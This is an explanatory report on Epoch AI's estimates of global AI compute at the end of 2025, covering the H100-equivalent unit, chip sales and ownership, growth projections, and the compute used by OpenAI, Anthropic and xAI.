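# How much of the world's AI compute the leading labs use, and who uses the rest

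## What counts as AI compute, and who counts as using it?

AI compute is the computing power of chips built for artificial intelligence, which companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Demand for these chips surged after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. AI-related sales at Nvidia, the largest maker, more than quadrupled in 2023, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and the data centres that house them. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers, including OpenAI, probably used less than half in total.

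Most of the compute that these labs do not use is in use elsewhere. Some of it ranks posts and advertisements on Instagram, and more of it probably generates images and video or runs freely downloadable language models for smaller firms. The labs' own chips are also idle some of the time. Across the large AI data centres that Epoch AI surveys, several of which serve OpenAI and Anthropic, average power consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

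Most of the evidence on who uses what comes from three Epoch AI datasets, each of which answers a different question.

- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the main makers have sold or delivered. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates its release to January 8, 2026. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and more recently the Chinese maker Cambricon.
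- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among the companies that own them, with a large remainder under "Other".
- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), launched in September 2026, estimates how much compute five leading developers have for their own work.

Some of the datasets depend on others. Chip makers seldom publish unit counts, so the institute estimates them for Nvidia and AMD from revenue and average prices. An error there carries over into the ownership figures, and then into the estimates for the labs inside Google and Meta, which start from what the parent company owns. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rely on other evidence, such as electrical capacity, cloud spending and known data centres, so they provide a partial check. For each lab, the institute assigns every uncertain input a range of plausible values, repeats the calculation many times with random draws,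 and reports the median with a 90% interval. It acknowledges that some of those ranges involve guesswork.

### The H100-equivalent

Fleets of different chips need a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

The divisor is the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which each occupy eight binary digits. That speed is 1,979 teraFLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and a teraFLOP is a trillion of them. Nvidia's product page lists twice that speed, 3,958 teraFLOP per second, because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Most AI work cannot use the shortcut, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre survey halves Nvidia's figure.

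Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives a peak of 4,614 teraFLOP per second for the seventh generation of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 yields 2.33, so one million of these chips amount to about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower. *Trainium2 Architecture*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives a peak of 1,299 teraFLOP per second, so one million Trainium2 chips amount to about 0.66 million H100e. The million Google chips can calculate about three and a half times as fast as the million Amazon chips, a difference that a raw chip count wouldn't show.

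Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds because developers now widely use 8-bit arithmetic to train and run models. For chips that lack it, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds. The choice makes little difference in the two examples, where the makers' 16-bit figures give almost the same ratios, 2.33 for the TPU and 0.67 for Trainium2.

H100e is based on a chip's maximum speed, so it leaves out other things that affect how much useful work the chip does, such as memory speed. A chip running a model for users spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and Trainium2 reads its memory 87% as fast as an H100 although it counts as only 0.66 H100e. Newer chips can also improve by more than their peak speed suggests. Nvidia cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which an H100 served one open model for about $0.09 per million tokens (fragments of text) and the newer B200 did so for about $0.02, although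 the B200's peak 8-bit speed is only a little over twice the H100's. The two chips ran different software, so hardware does not explain the whole gap, but H100e would not reflect the gap whatever its cause. H100e is therefore a better measure of how much capacity exists and who has it than of how much work gets done.

### From gigawatts to chips

Companies often describe a fleet by its electricity instead of its chips. OpenAI, for instance, has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). Converting this to H100e requires knowing which equipment the figure covers.

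An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the ordinary processors, memory and networking parts in the server around it, which brings the total to about 1,275 watts per chip. Switches between servers and other supporting machines add another 14%, for 1,453 watts. This is the chip's share of *IT power*, the peak electricity that computing equipment alone draws. *Total facility power* also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at the very largest data-centre companies and 1.4 times elsewhere, so an H100 accounts for roughly 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts of a site's capacity.

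One gigawatt of IT power therefore runs about 688,000 H100s. If the gigawatt covers the whole facility, and the facility draws 1.4 times its IT power, it runs about 490,000. When a company announces "a gigawatt" without saying which it means, its compute could be nearly a third lower than the IT-power figure.

The type of chip matters even more, because newer designs do more calculation per watt. The table applies the same arithmetic to three chips, using the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The GB200 row is for a single chip in its most common server. The chip belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's. Amazon has not published Trainium2's server power, so that entry is an estimate.

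| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | 688,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | 754,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 W | 1,210,000 |

A gigawatt of GB200s provides about 75% more compute than a gigawatt of H100s. Real fleets mix chip generations, and most labs' mixes are not public. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling at about that time. A gigawatt of Nvidia chips equals roughly 945,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) under the mix Epoch infers for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

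### Sold and operational compute

Chip makers record a sale before the chip is in use. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The assembler then ships the servers to a data centre, where technicians install and connect them. *Sold compute* is the capacity that makers have sold or delivered by a given date, and *operational compute* is the part already running in data centres. The *deployment lag* is the time between sale and first use.

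Hard evidence on the lag is scarce. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in 2025 and had cut this to "within weeks" by the end of that year, but installation is only part of the lag. Epoch AI assumes a total lag of 1.5 to 6 months.

The lag between selling chips and running them matters because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, or grew about 32% a quarter at a steady pace. At that rate, a lag of one quarter means only about 76% of sold compute is running at any moment, and a lag of two quarters means only 58%. The difference is more than 3 million H100e out of the roughly 20 million that makers had sold by the end of 2025. The assumed lag also changes every lab's share of the world total. If a lab's own compute is known from its data centres or power capacity, a longer lag raises its share, because the world total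 shrinks while the lab's figure barely changes.

### Owning, renting and using

The *hyperscalers* (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the world's AI compute. They rent much of it to other companies as cloud services. They also supply their own AI labs with it, and Google and Meta use some to run large recommendation and advertising systems. Epoch AI has no clear ranking of these uses by size.

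Who owns a chip is therefore a poor guide to who uses it. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, the ownership dataset lists them under Amazon and the usage dataset lists them under Anthropic, so adding the two together would count them twice. Likewise, a chip that Google rents to Anthropic counts towards Anthropic's compute, not that of Google's own lab.

The usage dataset covers five developers, which this report calls the "frontier labs". Epoch AI chose them because it believes they had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026. All five are based in the United States. The leading Chinese labs compete with them on model quality but are not yet in the data, so the remainder includes the Chinese labs' compute.

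OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses. It rents mostly Nvidia chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also rents, mainly from Amazon and Google, so it uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia chips. xAI is Elon Musk's AI lab, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and is called SpaceXAI in recent sources. It has relied on two SpaceX data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, along with some rented capacity. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which gave Anthropic the use of more than 220,000 chips that SpaceX still owns.

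Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of companies that own enormous numbers of AI chips. Google supplies its lab with TPUs and Nvidia chips. Meta owns mostly Nvidia chips and some from AMD, and began signing large rental deals in 2025. Neither company publishes how much of its compute goes to its lab. Epoch AI tries to count the compute used for basic research and for developing and running frontier models, and to exclude compute for the parent's core business, such as choosing advertisements. It acknowledges that this division is imprecise, since a lab's research may also improve the parent's older products.

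In all five cases, "use" means the capacity available to the lab. The institute does not model how busy the chips are, so a lab that rents 100,000 chips and leaves a tenth of them idle overnight still counts as using 100,000.

The definition covers two kinds of work. *Research compute* is used to run experiments and train models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that produces a named model as only the last step in a long process of exploration, which includes experiments at various scales. *Inference* means running a trained model, mostly to serve users.

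Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. The lab does not control the chips that run these services and may be unable to move that compute to research. Epoch AI follows each lab's accounting in deciding whether to count it. Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue, so its total includes that compute. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute and booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's service, so its total leaves that compute out. Whether this compute is counted may shift either lab's estimate by around 10 to 25%, and treating the two labs alike would raise OpenAI's total relative to Anthropic's.

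## How much AI compute did the world have at the end of 2025?

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, about two-thirds of it during 2025. Chips equivalent to between 12 and 18 million H100s were probably running in data centres by then. The first figure depends on how well outsiders can work out chip counts from financial reports, and the second also depends on how long chips take to enter use after they are sold.

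### Counting the chips

Nvidia sold about two-thirds of the total, so its figures matter most. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's "compute" revenue, which covers AI chips and servers but not networking equipment, and was $102 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's earnings commentary, and divides each part by an estimated price. For July to September 2025, for instance, it estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s, an upgraded Blackwell chip, at about $43,000 each, for $23 billion in revenue. Each B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, so these chips add up to about 1.4 million H100e.

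The prices are uncertain because few customers disclose what they pay and because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. The institute therefore uses price ranges, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or its successor, the H200, in 2024. If the true average price is 10% higher than the estimate, the number of chips is about 9% lower than estimated.

Nvidia has disclosed enough for one good check on these results. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If every Blackwell is as fast as the model assumes, Huang's numbers come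 to about 0.9 million H100e more than the model's, or roughly 8% of Nvidia's total at that date. The true gap may be smaller, because some Blackwell variants are cheaper and slower.

The evidence for Google comes from Broadcom, the chip company that does the detailed design of TPUs, orders their manufacturing and sells them to Google. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and its executives attributed about 65% of such revenue to custom chips. Google was by far the largest buyer of custom chips, so the institute infers that it spent about $12 billion on TPUs. The institute estimates TPU prices by adding up the cost of the parts and applying a profit margin for Broadcom of 50 to 65%. By this method, the newest TPU, Ironwood, costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and Google about $12,000 to buy.

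Dividing spending by price gives a number of TPUs, but their computing power depends heavily on the TPU model. The older v5e costs about two-thirds as much as its successor, the v6e, but is about a fifth as fast. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer models sooner than Epoch had assumed. According to its *Changelog*, the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total compute by 36%.

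The institute's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 sales, about 2.5 million chips, was about 1.8 times its later figure. The institute had estimated how many chips were in two large data centres that serve Anthropic, then scaled up using assumptions about those sites' share of all Trainium2 chips. In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", and the institute adopted that number.

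AMD and Huawei contribute less to the total. AMD said that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024, but it seldom reports them separately from its other data-centre products, so the 2025 figures depend on guesses about their share of revenue. For Huawei, the institute combines outside analysts' estimates to get about 800,000 chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department put the number at only 200,000, which would lower the world total by about 0.4 million H100e, or 2%. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, which adds less than 30,000 H100e.

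The table below gives each maker's total. The last column comes from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The AMD total is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates through September 2025 and Voronoi's figure for the final quarter.

| Maker | Main evidence | Sold by end of 2025 (million H100e) | Approximate share | Sold October–December 2025 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
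| Nvidia | Revenue and prices | Over 13 | Two-thirds | 2.96 |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and production costs | 3.7 | 19% | 0.98 |
| AMD | Partly disclosed revenue | 1.2 | 6% | 0.23 |
| Amazon | Company's chip count | About 1 | 5% | 0.22 |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | 0.7 | 4% | 0.13 |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the announcement from January 2026, gives a lower total of "more than 15 million" H100e. The Nvidia data then ended in October 2025, so that total left out most of the last quarter of 2025, when chipmakers sold about 4.5 million H100e. The later TPU revision added roughly 0.8 million H100e and the Trainium2 revision removed roughly 0.7 million, so the two almost cancelled out.

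The world total would be about 17 million, rather than 20 million, if the true figures for Nvidia and Google were all at the low end of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, and about 23 million if they were all at the high end. Most of the intervals, which each cover a single chip and quarter, span about a factor of two, but those for Nvidia's main chips in 2025 are narrower, at about 15% either way. The count also omits some chips, including Intel's, those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI believes these make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. The count still includes chips that owners have retired, but this probably matters less because sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

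Epoch AI estimates that running all these chips at full power would take about 30 GW of electricity, including cooling and other equipment. That is close to the peak demand of New York State.

### From sold to running

In its reference case, Epoch AI assumes that chips start running one quarter after makers sell them. The chips running at the end of December 2025 would then be those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. A lag of two quarters gives about 12 million, and a lag of half a quarter, the shortest in Epoch AI's range, gives about 18 million.

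CoreWeave's drop in installation time from three months to a matter of weeks supports the higher figures, at least for experienced operators at the end of 2025. Installation was harder at the start of that year. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, tall cabinets that most often hold 72 linked chips. Epoch AI notes that heating problems then delayed or ended at least some of those orders. These problems are weaker evidence about the lag than CoreWeave's figures, since a delayed order can push back the sale as well as the installation. They also seem to have eased quickly, as Nvidia said that hyperscalers were deploying almost 1,000 of these racks a week by April 2025.

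A single average lag can mislead even if the average is right, partly because companies grow at different speeds. Epoch AI assumes the same range of lags for Google and Meta, but its central estimates are that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running at the end of 2025. Google's percentage was lower because its stock had grown faster, so recent purchases made up more of it.

Another reason is that "sold" means slightly different things for different makers. Nvidia counts a chip as sold when it delivers it to its immediate customer. Amazon's 1.4 million "landed" chips may already have been in use, in which case subtracting a quarter's worth would wrongly remove about 0.2 million H100e. New designs can also distort the result if their racks take longer to install than older servers, because each delayed chip provides more compute than an older one. Blackwell chips provided most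 of the compute sold in 2025, so a delay affecting only them would have held back much of the year's new capacity.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These are shares of compute sold, including chips that were not yet running.

Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies, then checks the result against their capital spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. Epoch AI raised it because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia's products made up less of Meta's spending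 in 2025, even as Meta was investing more in AI. The five companies' share of all AI compute is well above their share of Nvidia's sales because Google and Amazon also own the chips they design.

Google owned the most AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that was in TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), and the rest was in Nvidia chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the world total.

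Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. Their holdings rose from roughly 244,000 H100e at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to the institute's figures in the newsletter *Weekly*, but holdings in the rest of the world grew faster. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Even if all were H100s, 100,000 chips would be about half a percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

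Chips are also not always located in their owner's country. An American company can own chips in a third country, and a Chinese company can rent them there. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records and production data suggest that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

Many smaller owners hold most of the remaining quarter. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, as probably the most important group. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Businesses and national laboratories also own some chips. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of those projects, so they overlap with the neoclouds.

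### The money behind the chips

Hyperscalers pay for most of this through capital expenditure (*capex*), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, according to Epoch AI. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Amazon spent the most, although a large minority of its capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Together the five spent over $400 billion.

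The five companies' capex has been growing by about 70% a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that they were telling investors to expect similar growth in 2026, which would bring their combined capex to about $700 billion. Epoch AI expected AI capex by all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. It is much less certain whether spending can keep growing this fast.

Chips account for only part of capital spending. Nvidia's products made up roughly 30% of it at Microsoft and Meta in 2024. Much of the rest goes to buildings, power equipment, networks and ordinary servers.

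Chipmakers sold about 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, while hyperscaler capex rose 70%. Falling prices explain much of the difference. An H100 cost about $28,000 in 2024. A GB200 costs about $37,000 but provides as much compute as 2.53 H100s, or about $14,600 per H100-equivalent (H100e). A buyer who switched from H100s to GB200s got nearly twice as much compute for the same money. Prices usually fall more slowly than that. The institute estimates that compute per dollar improves by about 30% a year over the long run, which would turn a 70% rise in AI spending into roughly 2.2 times as much new compute.

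### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI has estimated that global AI computing capacity grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It describes this as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to the compute sold in each quarter. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Both figures measure growth in new compute, but the first includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold after ChatGPT's release.

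The accumulated stock's growth rate changes more slowly than that of sales. Estimates from before 2024 exist only for Nvidia and Google. Their quarterly sales add up to a stock of about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023, 5.6 million at the end of 2024 and 17 million at the end of 2025. This stock grew by a factor of 3.6 in 2024 and about 3 in 2025.

If the amount of compute added each year keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 annually, the total stock's growth will move towards the same rate. The series below starts from a stock that tripled in 2025.

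| Year | New compute (million H100e) | Stock at year-end (million H100e) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0 times |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7 times |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6 times |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5 times |

The stock at the end of 2024 was small compared with what makers sold in 2025, so it tripled. By the end of 2025 it was larger relative to the next year's sales, and the same growth in sales has a smaller effect. If the stock grew by a factor *G* last year and additions grow by a factor *g*, the stock's next growth factor is:

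1 + *g* × (1 − 1/*G*)

With *G* = 3 and *g* = 2.5, the result is 2.67. Once *G* equals *g*, *G* stays at that value. A slowdown in chip sales therefore takes several years to show up fully in the world total.

The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. Growth in additions might slow further, as some of the data since 2024 suggest, although the trend is not statistically significant. Growth might also recover, because the recent figures may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

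In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that describes the stock over the year to September 2026, a rough estimate is that sold compute rose from about 16 million H100e to about 42 million. Broadcom's TPU shipments grew at a similar pace, rising 2.5 times from about 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 to about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. However, TPU shipments had doubled in a single quarter, so a yearly comparison for one company depends a good deal on which quarters it uses.

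### Does H100e miss some of the growth?

The 2.6-fold figure comes from a comparison by Epoch AI's Jason Li that tests H100e as a unit. Li built an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and for how quickly chips exchange data, which H100e leaves out, and combined it with the data on chip sales. Over the year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, the capacity for *agentic inference*, the work of running AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times.

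The capacity to run agents thus rose by about 77% for each H100e in the stock, so growth in the world's H100e total understates how much more of this work the hardware could do by late 2026. If the gain comes mainly from newer chips, a lab with many Blackwells can also run more agents than a lab with the same H100e total in older chips, and its share of the world's H100e understates its share of the capacity to run agents. The 4.6-fold figure applies to running agents and does not carry over to training, where the balance between arithmetic, memory and communication can differ.

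## How much did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use at the end of 2025?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, Anthropic's at 1.19 million and xAI's at 615,000. One million H100e could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The table below gives the main evidence for each estimate.

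| Lab | Main evidence | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Electrical capacity disclosed by OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| xAI | Chips in two known data centres | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

xAI's interval is the narrowest because SpaceX has described what its two main data centres contain. Anthropic's is the widest because the main figure for its capacity comes from a competitor.

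### OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's compute was 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. She was arguing that OpenAI's revenue rises in step with its compute. She does not define what the gigawatts measure, but Epoch AI reads them as capacity at the end of each year. The 2025 figure is enough electricity for roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

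Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that the power figures mean IT power and a 10% probability that they also cover cooling and other building loads. It favors IT power partly because technology companies quote it more often, and partly because the wider reading would give OpenAI a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is fairly weak, because a total that low requires facilities that draw about 1.7 times their IT power, the top of Epoch AI's range. With the more usual ratios of 1.2 to 1.4, OpenAI would have had about 1.2 to 1.5 million H100e, which is harder to dismiss as too low.

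Epoch AI then works out which chips used the electricity. OpenAI reportedly signs long contracts, so a chip that joins its fleet tends to stay for years. Epoch therefore matches the capacity OpenAI adds each year to Nvidia's recent sales, dividing it among chip types by their share of the total power drawn by the chips sold. If Nvidia sold a million 1,500-watt chips and a million 1,000-watt chips, Epoch would assign 60% of OpenAI's new power to the larger chip and 40% to the smaller one.

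This method implies that OpenAI had about 148 Hopper chips for every 100 Blackwells at the end of 2025. A Hopper accounts for 1,453 watts of IT power and 1 H100e, and a Blackwell for 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100e. The conversion then takes three steps:

- A group of 148 Hoppers and 100 Blackwells draws about 424 kilowatts and provides 401 H100e.
- 1.9 GW can run about 4,480 such groups, which contain 663,000 Hoppers and 448,000 Blackwells.
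- Those chips provide about 1.8 million H100e.

The Blackwells in this example use about half the power and provide 63% of the compute. With 1.9 GW, OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100e if it had used only Hoppers, or 2.3 million if it had used only Blackwells. The full model also includes older Nvidia A100s, which do less computation per watt, and its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e.

The table below changes one input at a time, using the ranges in Epoch AI's model, and leaves the others at their central values.

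| Uncertain input | Range | OpenAI's compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a chip's sale and its use | 6 months to 1.5 months | 1.4–2.0 |
| Power for switches and supporting machines | 35% to 0% on top of server power | 1.5–2.0 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | True power 10% lower to 20% higher | 1.5–2.0 |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW | 50 megawatts either way | 1.7–1.8 |
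| Figure covers whole facilities (10% chance) | Facility power 1.7 to 1.1 times IT power | 1.0–1.6 |

The deployment lag matters because Blackwells only began selling in volume around the end of 2024. With a long lag, more of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 would have been Hoppers, and the same electricity would have powered less compute. The method would also give a wrong estimate if OpenAI received Blackwells much sooner or later than Nvidia's average customer. OpenAI has made deals for AMD chips and Amazon's Trainium, and is developing its own chip with Broadcom, but the institute assumes that none of these reached a significant scale in 2025.

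OpenAI's cloud spending gives a second estimate of its compute, independent of the power figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If its spending grew steadily, it had reached an annual rate of about $24.4 billion by the end of 2025. At $1.70 an hour, renting one H100e for a year costs about $14,900, so $24.4 billion would rent about 1.64 million of them for a year.

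That is also the median of Epoch AI's spending model, which has a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The interval is wide largely because the prices OpenAI pays for compute are not public. August 2025 surveys by the research firm SemiAnalysis imply $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour on long contracts, and at those prices the same spending would rent 1.7 to 2.1 million H100e. OpenAI may have paid more, since it signed some contracts earlier and a cloud bill can include more than chips.

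The two medians for 2025 differ by only 6%, but some of that closeness may be luck, since the methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000. We also can't tell from the spending estimate what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW, because the estimate's interval includes most of the totals that the whole-facility reading would produce. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while the spending method has to convert yearly totals into a rate on a single day.

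OpenAI's accounts suggest that the $16.3 billion press reports give for its cloud compute spending is at least roughly right. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's leaked audited statement for 2025 shows total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. The Microsoft payments and the press figure may not cover the same things, since OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, and its payments to Microsoft may include more than compute.

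Nvidia wrote in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", renting through Nvidia's cloud customers, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026. This may be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. If nearly all of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e came from Nvidia chips, they would make up about 13% of the compute Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

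OpenAI's compute is harder to estimate from known data centres, because the company spreads its work over many sites. In Epoch AI's survey, four large sites that list OpenAI as a user held about 980,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The largest was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, with 370,000, followed by Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 250,000. OpenAI shares two of the four with Microsoft, so its share of the total is unknown. At least 760,000 of its estimated 1.74 million H100e must have been at other sites.

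### Anthropic

Anthropic did not disclose its electrical capacity for 2025, and Epoch AI uses a figure from OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo that compared its own 1.9 GW in 2025 with an estimated 1.4 GW for Anthropic, according to Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve" and that a shortage of compute would limit Anthropic's products.

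OpenAI had an interest in giving a low number. When it sent the memo, both companies were moving towards stock-market listings, as Quartz (2026) reported, and OpenAI was presenting compute as its advantage. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, which allows for a larger error than its range for OpenAI's own capacity. The low end also covers most of the risk that the 1.4 GW figure includes power for cooling.

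Anthropic's gigawatts convert differently from OpenAI's because its fleet includes Trainium2 chips and TPUs. The institute estimates that Trainium2 accounted for 52% of Anthropic's power, with a range of 35 to 70%. It treats the rest as a single group, because Nvidia chips and TPUs provide similar amounts of compute per watt. With the model's central power figure of 1,377 megawatts, the calculation is:

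- Trainium2: 716 megawatts × 754 H100e per megawatt = 540,000 H100e
- Nvidia chips and TPUs: 661 megawatts × 977 H100e per megawatt = 646,000 H100e
- Total: about 1.19 million H100e

The Trainium2 share is uncertain, but it affects the estimate much less than the power figure does. Raising the share from 20% to 80% would lower the median by 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. If the original mix of chips is kept, 1.0 GW would give about 0.87 million H100e and 1.9 GW about 1.64 million.

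#### Project Rainier

The best physical evidence for Anthropic's compute is Project Rainier, a group of Trainium data centres that Amazon is building for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that its main campus, in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Those chips provide about 470,000 H100e and draw more than 600 megawatts. Reports widely describe the campus as built for Anthropic, so Anthropic was probably its only or main user.

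Amazon also has a site in Madison, Mississippi, with about 210,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst says Amazon allocates it to Anthropic, and the institute thinks this is likely. If so, Anthropic had about 680,000 H100e across the two sites, not counting its Nvidia chips or TPUs.

Trainium2 chips totaling 680,000 H100e would draw about 0.9 GW, or 65% of Anthropic's estimated power, which is near the top of the institute's range for the Trainium2 share. Those chips would be about three-quarters of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed by early 2026. Both shares are plausible, since Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for the chip. If the remaining 0.48 GW ran Nvidia chips and TPUs, Anthropic's total would be about 1.15 million H100e, close to the published median. This agreement depends on the memo for the size of that remainder. The campuses alone show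 only that Anthropic probably had well over half a million H100e.

#### Why the spending looks too low

Anthropic's reported spending suggests a smaller fleet than the memo or the published medians do. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent. It had 74% of OpenAI's power according to the memo, and 68% of OpenAI's compute according to the published medians. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, so the memo's obvious bias cannot explain why its figure is higher than the spending suggests.

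Epoch AI suggests several explanations: Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or use more power for the same compute, or the two figures may use different accounting methods. The estimate already includes the difference in efficiency, which lowers Anthropic's share only from 74% to 68%.

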